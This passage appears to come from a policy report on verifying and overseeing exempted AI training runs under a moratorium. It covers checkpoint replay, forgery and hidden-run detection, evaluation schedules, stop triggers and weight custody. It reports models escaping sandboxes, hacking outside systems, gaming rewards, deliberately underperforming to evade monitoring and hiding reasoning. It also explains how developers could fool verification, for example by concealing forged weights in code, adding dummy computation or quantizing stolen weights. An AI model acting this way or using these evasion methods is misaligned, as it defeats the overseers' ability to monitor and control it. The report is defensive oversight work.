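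The tests have gaps that matter for a medical exemption. The memory effect weakens near the end of training, which is probably when the specialised medical data would be used. Choi and colleagues also say their protocol can't detect small additions of data and doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance.

Forgers can also hide the forgery in the training code. Baker and colleagues describe a training program that overwrites the weights with finished values hidden in its data files. Such a run might match perfectly when recomputed, so inspectors still have to read the code.

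An exempted developer would have less freedom to forge than the developers in these papers, because it would file fingerprints during training. It would have to invent each false checkpoint within 12 minutes and keep all its later filings consistent with it. It could still prepare a forgery before the run began, but the authority could prevent some of this advance forgery by adding its own random number to the seed on the day it approved the run.

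### Why identical code can give different weights

Even an honest replay may not match the original run exactly, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order of the calculation. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 16-bit numbers. Adding 65,504 and -65,504 and then 1 gives 1. But if the computer adds -65,504 and 1 first, it gets -65,503, which the format can't represent, so it rounds to -65,504. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

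AI chips split each large sum among many parallel units, and different chip models split it differently. Badash and colleagues multiplied the same two short lists of numbers on two Nvidia chips and got 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. Over a long training run, such differences can produce noticeably different weights.

Recomputing on the same type of chip is the simplest solution. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, could repeat their training runs exactly on one type of chip but not across types. They tested models with up to 117 million weights and left training across many chips for later work. With 1,024 chips, the developer would also have to fix the order in which the chips' results are combined.

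If exact agreement is too difficult, the authority can set a tolerance. Choi and colleagues use a measure from the proof-of-learning literature:

error = distance(R, E) / average of distance(R, S) and distance(E, S)

Here S is the starting checkpoint, E is the declared end checkpoint and R is the replayed one. If E and R are each 10 units from S and 0.2 units from each other, the error is 2%. The formula divides the gap between E and R by the distance travelled because a small gap is weak evidence of a match if the weights hardly moved.

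One overall distance can conceal a large change to a few weights. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares gradients, the corrections that each training step calculates for the weights. Honest trial runs on different chips show how much the gradients normally differ, and the verifier rejects differences above that limit. In tests across ten types of GPU, no attack succeeded, including one by an attacker who knew the limit and stayed within it. The same attack defeated both proof-of-learning and the method of Choi and colleagues in at least one setting.

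OVIG added 14.3% overhead to training, not counting the trial runs. It wrongly rejected less than 0.5% of honest work under fixed settings. If that rate applied to each segment, the chance of at least one false alarm in 60 checks could be as high as 26%, so a single failed replay shouldn't count as proof of a violation. Su and colleagues designed the protocol for post-training of existing models, so it might suit the hospital group's run better than the example run.

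Other methods remove the differences altogether:

- Srivastava and colleagues calculate with extra digits, then round, and record the direction whenever a number is close to the boundary. The verifier copies those decisions. This gave identical weights on three types of GPU but took 20% to 40% longer for the developer and 30% to 70% longer for the verifier.
- Arun and colleagues make every chip add numbers in the same order. Training a model with a billion weights this way took about 60% longer on an A100. With the same slowdown, the example run would take 138 days instead of 86.
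- Badash and colleagues worked out how three generations of Nvidia chips round and add, and reproduced their matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. The developer doesn't have to change anything. But large-scale replay on ordinary processors would be slow, and a training run includes other operations too.

Exact results also make disputes easier to settle. Suppose the developer and the inspectors disagree about one segment of the example run. Both rerun it and compare fingerprints at the midpoint, then at the midpoint of the half that contains the first difference, and so on. Nine rounds narrow 500 steps to one. They then follow the procedure in *Verde* and compare fingerprints for each operation within that step until they find the first mismatch.

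A neutral referee needs to repeat only the disputed operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. If American inspectors rejected a Chinese laboratory's segment, a third country could check who was right without a large cluster. If the check accepts results that differ within a tolerance, there may be no single wrong operation to find, and the two governments would have to argue about statistics instead.

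### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer proves mathematically that it performed a calculation correctly. The authority, or anyone else, can check the proof quickly without repeating the calculation or seeing the weights or data. This would be ideal for sites with trade secrets or patient records, but proving a full training run takes far too much computation.

The best-known system for neural networks, Kaizen, proves each step of training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that this takes about 15 minutes per step for a network with about 10 million weights. Srivastava and colleagues report 22 minutes, compared with six seconds for their replay method. At 15 minutes per step, proving the example run's 5 million steps would take over 140 years for a network of that size, and the run's model is 5,000 times larger.

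Arun and colleagues estimated in 2025 that producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the calculation itself. At that ratio, proving one of the example run's 10,000 segments would take as much computation as the entire run.

Proofs take less computation when training changes only a small set of added weights. The system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) takes about 17 seconds to prove a step on 2,048 tokens, and a laptop can check the final proof in under a fifth of a second. The hospital group trains on 200 billion tokens, so proving its run at that speed would take about 50 years on one machine.

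Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by having the developer prove how well the finished model predicts some text. The developer first commits to the weights, and the auditor then chooses the text. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds and verifying them took under half a second. An authority could use this method to check a declared pre-training loss without seeing the weights. However, the proof doesn't cover how the developer trained the model, so it can't confirm a compute budget.

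Rounding is a problem here too. Existing systems usually convert a model's numbers to integers and prove that version of the calculation. In *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (November 2026), Das, Gupta and colleagues present what they believe are the first efficient proofs in which both sides calculate with rounding errors. The result is theoretical, and no working system exists for AI training yet. An authority checking a run in 2027 would have to rely on replay.

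### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. The authority must check that declarations are accurate, meaning that the developer did the work it declared and that this work complies with the rules. It must also check that declarations are complete, meaning that declared clusters did no other large-scale work and that no undeclared clusters exist. Replay mainly addresses accuracy.

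The framework has six layers, each of which could in principle cover all of these tasks.

| Layer | How it works | Trusted hardware it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record and sign what they run | The AI chips themselves |
| Network taps | Devices compare traffic between chips with the declared work | Taps, and chips to analyse the data |
| Analog sensors | Verifiers replay declared work and use power readings to look for anything else | Sensors, and a trusted cluster for replay |
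| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | None |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | None |
| National intelligence | Governments collect their own evidence | None |

The three layers without special hardware could start soonest, though a small, loyal team might keep a secret. Baker and colleagues expect that the other three could be circumvented until research makes substantial progress. They designed the framework for thousands of chips running for months, so the example run is at the low end of its range.

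A trusted cluster has to satisfy both the verifier and the host. In Baker and colleagues' design, the verifier supplies and secures the computers, while the host controls the room and limits what information leaves it. For the example run, the output could be as little as "pass" or "fail" for each segment. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart called such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order".

If Chinese inspectors refused to rely on Nvidia hardware and brought their own, the replay would have to allow for larger numerical differences. Replaying less of the run might make the hardware easier to secure. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for checking fine-tuning that records the values passed between groups of layers. A verifier can then rerun one group of layers for a few steps inside a protected part of a processor, instead of running the whole model.

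### Runs that nobody declared

Replay can't show that the declared run was the only one. If the developer used the cluster's spare capacity to train a second model, the first model's checkpoints would still be real, and every replay would match. Replay also doesn't check where the declared data came from. If an undeclared model had written some of the training text, replaying the run on that text would still produce the same weights.

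Replay can help indirectly by showing how long the declared work should take. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre account for its chip-hours, have verifiers confirm the entries, and show that too few hours remain for a forbidden run. Suppose each segment of the example run took 12 minutes according to the developer's records, but 8 minutes when inspectors repeated it on the same cluster. The developer would have to explain a third of the cluster's time, in which the cluster could have performed another 1.5 x 10^24 FLOP.

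A dishonest developer could disguise the gap by adding useless calculations to the declared code and skipping them in the real run. The replay would then take the full 12 minutes, and the developer could use the time saved in the real run for other work. Baker and colleagues suggest using software to search the code for calculations that don't affect the result, but expect this to be difficult.

Inspectors could also monitor the cluster's external connections. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint and a timestamp for all data that enters or leaves a cluster. The developer would later have to show that its declared work accounts for all the recorded traffic. An undeclared second run would normally need to bring in data and send out a model, and that traffic would not match the declaration.

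These methods apply only to clusters that the authority knows about. If an employee took a checkpoint and someone trained it further at a hidden site, replaying the declared run would not reveal this. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as dangerous models require less computation, the search for hidden chips will be the first part of enforcement to fail.

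## Capability evaluations during training and triggers to stop and report

Replaying segments of a training run can confirm that a developer trained a model as declared, but it doesn't show what the model can do. The authority therefore has to test checkpoints during training, and the exemption has to state which results would stop the run.

Under the MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, the state must hand over checkpoints on request, and the authority can order a pause if monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". Read literally, both provisions cover exempted runs. But the draft leaves the details of monitoring to an unwritten annex, so the tests, schedules and triggers below are inferences, mostly from what AI companies did in 2026.

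### How to test a checkpoint

Training doesn't have to stop for a test. The developer copies the latest checkpoint, and testers run the copy on separate chips:

1. They check the copy against the fingerprint that the developer filed for that checkpoint.
2. They give the copy a short round of post-training. A model halfway through pre-training only continues text, and may respond to an exam question by writing more exam questions.
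3. They put it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with the tools that the test allows.
4. They run the agreed tests, with several attempts at each task.
5. They compare the scores with the stop limits and with the developer's forecast.

For the example model, a billion tokens of post-training would take 3 x 10^20 FLOP, and generating a billion tokens of answers would take another 10^20. Sixteen H100s could do both in under a day at 40% utilisation. The total is about 0.01% of the run's compute, so most of the work is writing good tests and reading the results.

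Capability evaluations can themselves lead to security breaches. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their sandboxes during cybersecurity evaluations and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents that were stuck on a task had gone looking for answers elsewhere. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the escaped agents discussed with each other.

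According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks outside testers to cut the sandbox off from the internet, have the model look for ways out of it under close supervision, and confirm that every task has a solution. An authority's own testers would need the same rules.

### What an interim report would contain

The filing calendar for the example run has a progress report at every 10^24 FLOP. The second one, due on October 28, might look like this, with invented figures:

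| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Compute used | 2 x 10^24 FLOP, 1.41 million chip-hours |
| Loss on an agreed set of texts | 1.89 (forecast 1.89) |
| Medical exam questions | 71% (forecast 70%) |
| Laboratory problems in virology | 21% (forecast 20%, stop at 29%) |
| Computer hacking tasks | 4% (forecast 3%, stop at 15%) |
| Test conditions | 10 attempts per task, list of tools, 1 billion tokens of post-training |
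| Unexpected behaviour | In one test, the model opened a file containing the answers |
| Training errors | One batch of patient records used twice |
| Security incidents | None |
| Dismissed alerts | 12, each with a reason and a name |

The loss is the average of -ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15%. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula that predicts the loss from the number of weights P and training tokens D:

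loss ≈ 1.69 + 406.4 / P^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

For the example model, the formula predicts a loss of 1.912 at the first report, 1.889 at the second and 1.878 at the end. Small differences in loss matter. If the October checkpoint already had a loss of 1.878, it would be only 0.011 better than forecast, but by this formula, reaching that loss should take 50% more data. The constants depend on the data and the method, so a developer would fit its own curve to its scaling experiments and file it before training.

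Reports need a separate line for test conditions, because a developer could truthfully report very different results for the same model depending on how it was tested. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked its surroundings during the same cybersecurity test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT product.

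Some important events don't show up in any score. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises an error that affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error exposed the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, to the signal that rewards or penalises the model. This can teach a model to hide its real reasoning, which makes monitors that read the chain of thought less useful.

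The list of dismissed alerts is meant to address another problem Anthropic found. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automatic warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, which kept those tasks in use for longer. Inspectors who could see every dismissal could check a few of them.

### When to test

A monthly schedule is easy to plan around, but it doesn't limit how much training happens between tests. If the developer doubled its chips, it could perform 2.1 x 10^24 FLOP in 30 days. Testing each time the developer uses a fixed amount of compute avoids this, but if that amount were 10^24 FLOP, the model would reach the Strict Threshold before its first test.

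Testing at each doubling of compute puts more tests early on, when the model improves fastest. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework called for evaluations whenever compute more than doubled, Anthropic's 2023 policy used a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework set a target of sixfold. All three counted "effective compute", which also accounts for better algorithms. But the time between tests grows as training goes on. In the example run, doublings from 10^23 FLOP would put a test on October 16 and none in the next 40 days. A fourfold rule would leave the same gap at the end, with fewer tests before it.

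A combination works better:

| Date | Compute | Test |
|---|---|---|
| September 3 | 10^23 FLOP | Short, mainly to check that the tests work |
| September 12 | 4 x 10^23 | Short |
| September 29 | 10^24 | Full, with first interim report |
| October 28 | 2 x 10^24 | Full, with second interim report |
| November 11 | 2.5 x 10^24 | Short, before the final stage of specialised medical data |
| November 25 | 3 x 10^24 | Full, with notice of completion |
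| Any later post-training | Every few days | Short, with continuous monitoring |

Post-training needs its own evaluation schedule because a little reinforcement learning can quickly change a model's behaviour. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began gaming its rewards, partly by addressing notes to a "reviewer" nobody had mentioned. A monthly test might not have detected this until weeks after it began.

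Test results also take time. If the run continues during a three-day full test, the chips perform another 10^23 FLOP. Pausing training would cost about $150,000 in idle chips, at $2 per chip-hour. It seems reasonable to let training continue, provided the developer keeps the tested checkpoint and agrees to return to it if the result is bad.

### Five triggers

No draft lists the events that should stop an exempted run. A workable list might be:

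| Trigger | Who stops the run | First report | What allows a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous-capability score reaches its limit | Developer, immediately | 24 hours | Harder tests, stronger protections and the authority's written approval |
| The loss or a score is far better than forecast | Authority, if the explanation is inadequate | 3 days | A convincing explanation, with a lower compute ceiling if the method is stronger than declared |
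| Compute reaches the ceiling | Training software | 24 hours | Approval of a higher ceiling |
| An intruder reaches the weights or the training system | Developer's security staff | 1 hour if weights may be gone, otherwise 24 hours | A closed gap, and checkpoints that match their fingerprints |
| The model deceives its testers or leaves its sandbox | Automatic monitor or staff on call | 24 hours | Return to a checkpoint from before the behaviour, with repaired training tasks |

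Developers could leave minor cheating, such as the incident in the October report where the model opened the answer file, for the next interim report. If they had to stop training for every such case, they would either halt constantly or no longer look for cheating.

A result far above forecast should be a trigger even if the ability is harmless. It suggests that the developer's method is better than the one the authority approved, or that the model has had undeclared training. The test questions could also have leaked into the training data, which is fairly easy to check with new questions.

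The MIRI draft lets the technical body order a pause, which lasts until that body "deems it safe" to continue. The draft sets no criteria or time limit and provides no appeal. Because the technical body's decisions are subject to veto, the United States or China could apparently block a pause at one of its own laboratories. An exemption could avoid this by making the stop automatic and requiring a decision only for the restart, so that a veto would keep the run stopped.

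*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed a more detailed scheme for AI companies. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous abilities, and a developer whose model fails stops training it. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models. The first developer then contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds protections. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold.

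The scheme has four versions, which differ mainly in who enforces it and who permits a restart:

| Version | Who enforces the pause | Who decides on a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Each developer |
| Contract between developers | The other developers | Developers together |
| Shared auditor | Auditor | Auditor |
| Legal requirement | Regulator | Regulator, on the auditor's advice |

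A moratorium would use something close to the legal version. Alaga and Schuett think the danger threshold should be very high because a pause is so intrusive. This argument is weaker for exempted runs, which would be illegal without permission, so an authority could set a lower threshold. Their advice on restarts applies well to these runs. They suggest making the safety threshold stricter than the danger threshold, with harder and more varied tests, so that a developer can't make small changes until the model just passes.

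They would also pause similar models elsewhere, and the MIRI draft allows this by letting the authority stop a whole class of runs. Neither text defines "similar". For exempted runs, a shared training method would be a sensible test, because the authority would already have each developer's code fingerprint and list of methods.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI's pauses followed both the Hugging Face incident and a worrying capability result. On August 7, OpenAI told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's safety framework had committed it to pausing development at the "critical" level. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the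 company's first over safety.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes the company's response to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale. Other work resumed gradually as it met new isolation and monitoring standards, starting with safety research.

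Astra did not become less capable in the meantime. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and released the model. Stronger safeguards may be a reasonable condition for restarting when a company sells a general-purpose product. But hacking ability serves no declared purpose in an exempted medical model, so the authority could fairly ask the developer to return to an earlier checkpoint and change the data.

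Anthropic disclosed its pause on August 31. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic describes a narrower pause, covering only higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and software a model practises on. The company had built a classifier to detect escape attempts and had resumed most training. Some environments were still on hold pending a manual review or a better classifier.

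Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic was insisting its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. By the company's later account, part of its training was probably already paused at the time, but outsiders had no way to tell. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

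Anthropic's earlier repairs are a better model for restart conditions. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged problems in more than 10% of them, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before further use. An authority could check whether a developer had met a condition like that, which would be much harder with "improved safety culture."

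A rollback also uses part of the compute budget. The example run's ceiling leaves room for only two rollbacks of three days each, plus a little for ordinary faults. An authority might want to allow extra compute for safety rollbacks, so that developers aren't tempted to keep a bad checkpoint.

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had already trained the model by then. Under a moratorium, testing only before release comes late, because somebody then has to guard or destroy the weights of any model that fails.

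The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company has since proposed that all developers demonstrate adequate safeguards at successive capability thresholds. It would judge these partly by perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and was 6.6 for the example model in October. The proposal does not yet define a threshold or what counts as passing, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

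### Incident deadlines

Current laws set deadlines for reporting harm, and a few cover events inside a laboratory. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's deadlines are in the Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice.

| Source | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
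| SB 53 | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
| Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

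Most of these are too slow for an exempted run. A thief could copy the example model's 100 gigabytes of weights over a 25-gigabit link in about half a minute, and five days later the copy could be anywhere. SB 53 is also narrow, since three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

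Deadlines under SB 53 run from the discovery of an incident, and discovery can take a long time. OpenAI reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related outage on July 5 did not know about the board, and the company connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in only on July 20. In the eight weeks between the team's observation and that connection, the example run would have performed almost 2 x 10^24 FLOP. Deadlines under an exemption should therefore run from when any employee or monitor first records the event, even if nobody yet understands what it means.

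OpenAI's monitoring has since become much faster. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that in November the company added a system that automatically stops training if a model reaches the internet, and a way to halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. With systems like these, a 24-hour deadline for a first report is not a heavy burden.

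OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. The hospital group's reinforcement learning attempts took 5 x 10^22 FLOP, so monitoring them would take about another 10^22 FLOP. This computation doesn't train the model, and leaving it out of the compute budget would avoid penalising developers for monitoring closely.

### What a test can miss

A low score may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. If a model solves a task in 2% of its attempts, ten attempts have an 18% chance of at least one success, and a hundred have an 87% chance. A determined user could make a hundred attempts. Erben and colleagues add that models can now reason for longer before answering, which improves their performance without further training. An interim test should therefore allow at least as many attempts and as much reasoning as a well-funded user could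 afford.

A mid-run checkpoint also lacks abilities that the model will gain later in training. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, which improves the model, and the example run introduces its medical data late. Post-training can then change the model's behaviour as well as its skills. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model did not misbehave to the same degree before this training, so testing only the earlier version would have understated the risk.

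Models may also behave differently because they are being tested or trained. In its review of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found agents reasoning about how the test's grader worked. Many already had the correct answer but kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the grader would also check how they had found the answer. If a model expected that a high score on a virology test would change its training, it could have a reason to fail the test.

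OpenAI found that Astra sometimes escaped detection by deliberately underperforming in tests designed to evade monitoring, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. Its chain of thought was also substantially harder to monitor than its predecessor's, so reading the model's reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to catch deliberate underperformance.

Testers can check whether a model is hiding an ability by training a copy of the checkpoint on a few correct solutions. If the copy's score jumps after a handful of examples, the model probably had the ability already. Testers can also compare test scores with the loss, which would be harder for a model to manipulate during pre-training because every wrong prediction leads to a correction. This comparison is of little use for abilities that come from reinforcement learning.

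Outside testers help because they try things that the developer didn't. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests, and two outside groups investigated OpenAI's incident. Outsiders need the checkpoint to test properly, which is a good reason to keep the MIRI draft's right to demand one. Their independence from the developer is a separate problem.

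The stop limit has to be low enough to allow for the remaining uncertainty. Suppose experts judge that a score of 50% on the virology problems would be dangerous. With 200 problems, chance alone can shift a score by about 7 points either way. If scores typically rise by 4 points between reports and by 10 in post-training, the limit should be 50 - 7 - 4 - 10 = 29%, as in the October report.

Such a margin will sometimes stop a harmless run, especially one training a medical model, which is supposed to be good at biology. A limit on general virology knowledge would probably halt the example run for doing what the authority had approved. The test should instead focus on practical steps that a weapon maker needs and a doctor doesn't, such as making a pathogen spread more easily.

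## The final report and the custody of model weights

When the example run ends, the authority would want two documents from the developer: a closing report that compares the run with the declaration, and a custody declaration that lists every copy of the weights. Neither version of the MIRI draft requires these documents, so the contents described below are inferred. Both versions let the authority demand the final trained model from a monitored run, but they don't specify who keeps it afterwards or on what terms.

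### Comparing the run with the plan

Suppose the example run was delayed twice in November. The short test on November 11 gave a surprisingly high virology score, and training stopped for two days while the developer traced the result to leaked test questions. Later, a faulty chip corrupted the weights, and the developer repeated three days of training. The run ended on November 30, five days late, which moved the closing report to December 28.

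| Item | Declared | Actual | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 3 x 10^24 FLOP, ceiling 3.3 x 10^24 | 3.1 x 10^24 FLOP | Three days of repeated training |
| Training tokens in the final model | 10 trillion | 10 trillion plus 2 million | One batch of patient records used twice |
| Duration | 86 days | 91 days | Three days repeated, two days stopped |
| Chip serial numbers | 1,024 | 1,043 | 19 failed chips replaced |
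| Changes to the method | Only those on the agreed list | One restart from a checkpoint | On the agreed list |
| Final loss | 1.878 | 1.879 | Within the margin of error |
| Virology problems | 24%, limit 33% | 25% | Within the margin of error |

Each explanation should cite a notice that the developer filed at the time. If a three-day restart first appears in the closing report, the authority has good reason to ask what the chips were really doing.

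The test results must also come from the model the developer keeps. Baker and colleagues treat checking evaluation results as a separate task from checking how a model was trained, and a developer could pass the evaluation check by testing a weaker checkpoint. Each test report should therefore include the fingerprint of the weights tested, to be matched against the fingerprint filed at the end of training. If the exemption allows more post-training, the developer would have to repeat the tests afterwards and file a supplement.

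### Yearly accounts under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a precedent for comparing what an exemption allowed with what its holder did. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN body that administers the treaty, countries can obtain exemptions for uses they consider essential and must account for the chemicals the following year. The table lists the main entries from the Secretariat's *Reporting accounting framework for essential uses other than laboratory and analytical applications*, with invented amounts and a possible equivalent for AI.

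| Entry | Invented amount | Equivalent for the example run |
|---|---|---|
| Exempted | 10 tonnes | Ceiling of 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP |
| Acquired | 8 tonnes | 3.1 x 10^24 FLOP performed |
| Authorised but not acquired | 2 tonnes | 2 x 10^23 FLOP unused |
| On hand at the start of the year | 3 tonnes | Earlier models, if any |
| Used | 7 tonnes | No direct equivalent |
| Destroyed | 1 tonne | Deleted checkpoints |
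| On hand at the end of the year | 3 tonnes | Retained weights and checkpoints |

The country had 3 + 8 = 11 tonnes available. It used 7 and destroyed 1, so it carries 3 tonnes into the next year's account. A separate column records how much left the country inside exported products, much as an AI developer might report copies installed at hospitals.

Unused compute should expire with the exemption, so the developer can't save its 2 x 10^23 FLOP for a second, unapproved model.

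Critical-use exemptions have become rare. The Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2025) lists only one for 2024, which allowed Canada 3.857 tonnes of the pesticide methyl bromide, and Canada submitted its account. Countries have to include these accounts when they apply for further exemptions. A moratorium could copy this rule by refusing a new application until the authority has accepted the developer's last closing report.

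Two details of the treaty's general data reporting are also useful. Countries have to enter zero where they have nothing to report, because a blank could mean either "none" or "not checked", but 15 countries still left blanks in their data for 2023. The Ozone Secretariat also keeps a record of excess production that countries have stored for later destruction or another permitted use. The five parties with such stocks from 2023 all confirmed they had measures to prevent diversion. An AI authority would need more than a confirmation, since a developer can copy a stored checkpoint without reducing the stock.

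### Nuclear material accounting

Nuclear inspectors use a similar calculation to look for theft. They divide a plant into areas and draw up a balance for each one at regular intervals, as Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* explains. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for", and the US Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for* gives the formula:

MUF = (PB + X - Y) - PE

PB is the measured stock at the beginning, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the measured stock at the end. Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of uranium, receives 120 kg and ships 100 kg. Its recorded stock is then 520 kg. If staff measure 518 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for.

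For items that staff can count, such as sealed fuel rods, the difference should be zero, and any other figure needs investigating. For powders and liquids, the Department of Energy expects some difference because no measurement is exact, so inspectors compare it with the combined uncertainty of all the measurements.

This method works well for the time that chips spend computing. From September 1 to November 30, the example cluster had 1,024 x 24 x 91 = 2.24 million chip-hours available. The planned training took 2.11 million, the repeated training 74,000 and the stop 49,000, and together these account for all the available chip-hours. If the developer's records covered only 90 of the 91 days, about 25,000 chip-hours would be missing, which is enough for a run of more than three times the Monitored Threshold.

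Inspectors can count chips exactly, as they can fuel rods, but they have to measure FLOP, as they would a powder. A 2% error in measured utilisation would be about 6 x 10^22 FLOP, so a small undeclared run could fit within the margin of error.

Nuclear accounting detects theft because the thief has to take material away, which leaves some missing. The method fails for weights because copying a file leaves the original in place. If a developer declares three copies and an employee secretly makes a fourth, inspectors will still find three copies, matching the records.

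Transfers have the same problem. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* includes the "shipper/receiver difference", which is the difference between the amount the sender recorded and the amount the receiver measured. With weights, the two sides can compare fingerprints to confirm that the file arrived unchanged, but a match doesn't show whether the sender kept the file or someone copied it on the way.

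### How large the files are

An authority that can't count copies has to control the places where people could make them, and this is harder when the files are small. The table compares the MIRI draft's 25-gigabit limit for separate clusters with a link restricted to 4 kilobytes per second, which could carry about 1,000 tokens of text each second.

| File | Size | Time at 25 gigabits per second | Time at 4 kilobytes per second |
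|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint with everything needed to resume training | 600 GB | 3 minutes | 4.8 years |
| Weights, 16 bits each | 100 GB | 32 seconds | 289 days |
| Weights, rounded to 4 bits each | 25 GB | 8 seconds | 72 days |

Rounding the weights to 4 bits usually makes the model somewhat less accurate, but it remains usable. The rounded file fits on a cheap memory card, and because its fingerprint differs from the original's, a search for the declared fingerprint would miss it.

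A thief would also need very little hardware to run the model. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s has 1,280 GB of memory, enough to hold 12 copies of the 16-bit weights. The thief could train the model further on the same chips, up to the Monitored Threshold, without having to report it. The draft's controls on chips therefore offer little protection once the weights leave a declared site.

### What the custody declaration would contain

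The developer has to keep the intermediate checkpoints until the authority has finished replaying parts of the run. The example run produced 10,000 checkpoints on the way to the final model and about 350 more during the three days that it later repeated. Those 350 don't lead to the final model, but each one is a nearly finished model and has to appear in the declaration. An invented declaration might look like this:

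| Item | Entry on December 28, 2027 |
|---|---|
| Final weights | One fingerprint, 100 GB |
| Retained checkpoints | 10,350, each with a fingerprint, on 311 numbered drives |
| Storage sites | Training hall; a locked backup room in another city |
| People with access | Nine, by name and role; any copy needs two of them |
| Copies of the final weights | Three: two in the hall, one in the backup room |
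| Transfers | One, to the backup room on December 2; fingerprints matched |
| Deletions | None |
| Planned deletions | 10,338 checkpoints, once the authority accepts the closing report |
| Permitted further training | Up to 5 x 10^22 FLOP on clinical conversations, by the developer only, until June 30, 2028 |

The amount of further training allowed should count towards the original ceiling, which has room for it in this case. Any rounded or otherwise converted version of the weights should count as a new copy with its own fingerprint, because the developer will probably make one to run the model more cheaply.

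The declaration also has to stay current, so a developer could file an updated version every 90 days and immediately report any new copy or transfer of the weights. These duties would continue for as long as the weights exist, which could be many years after the training run ends.

### Who should keep the weights

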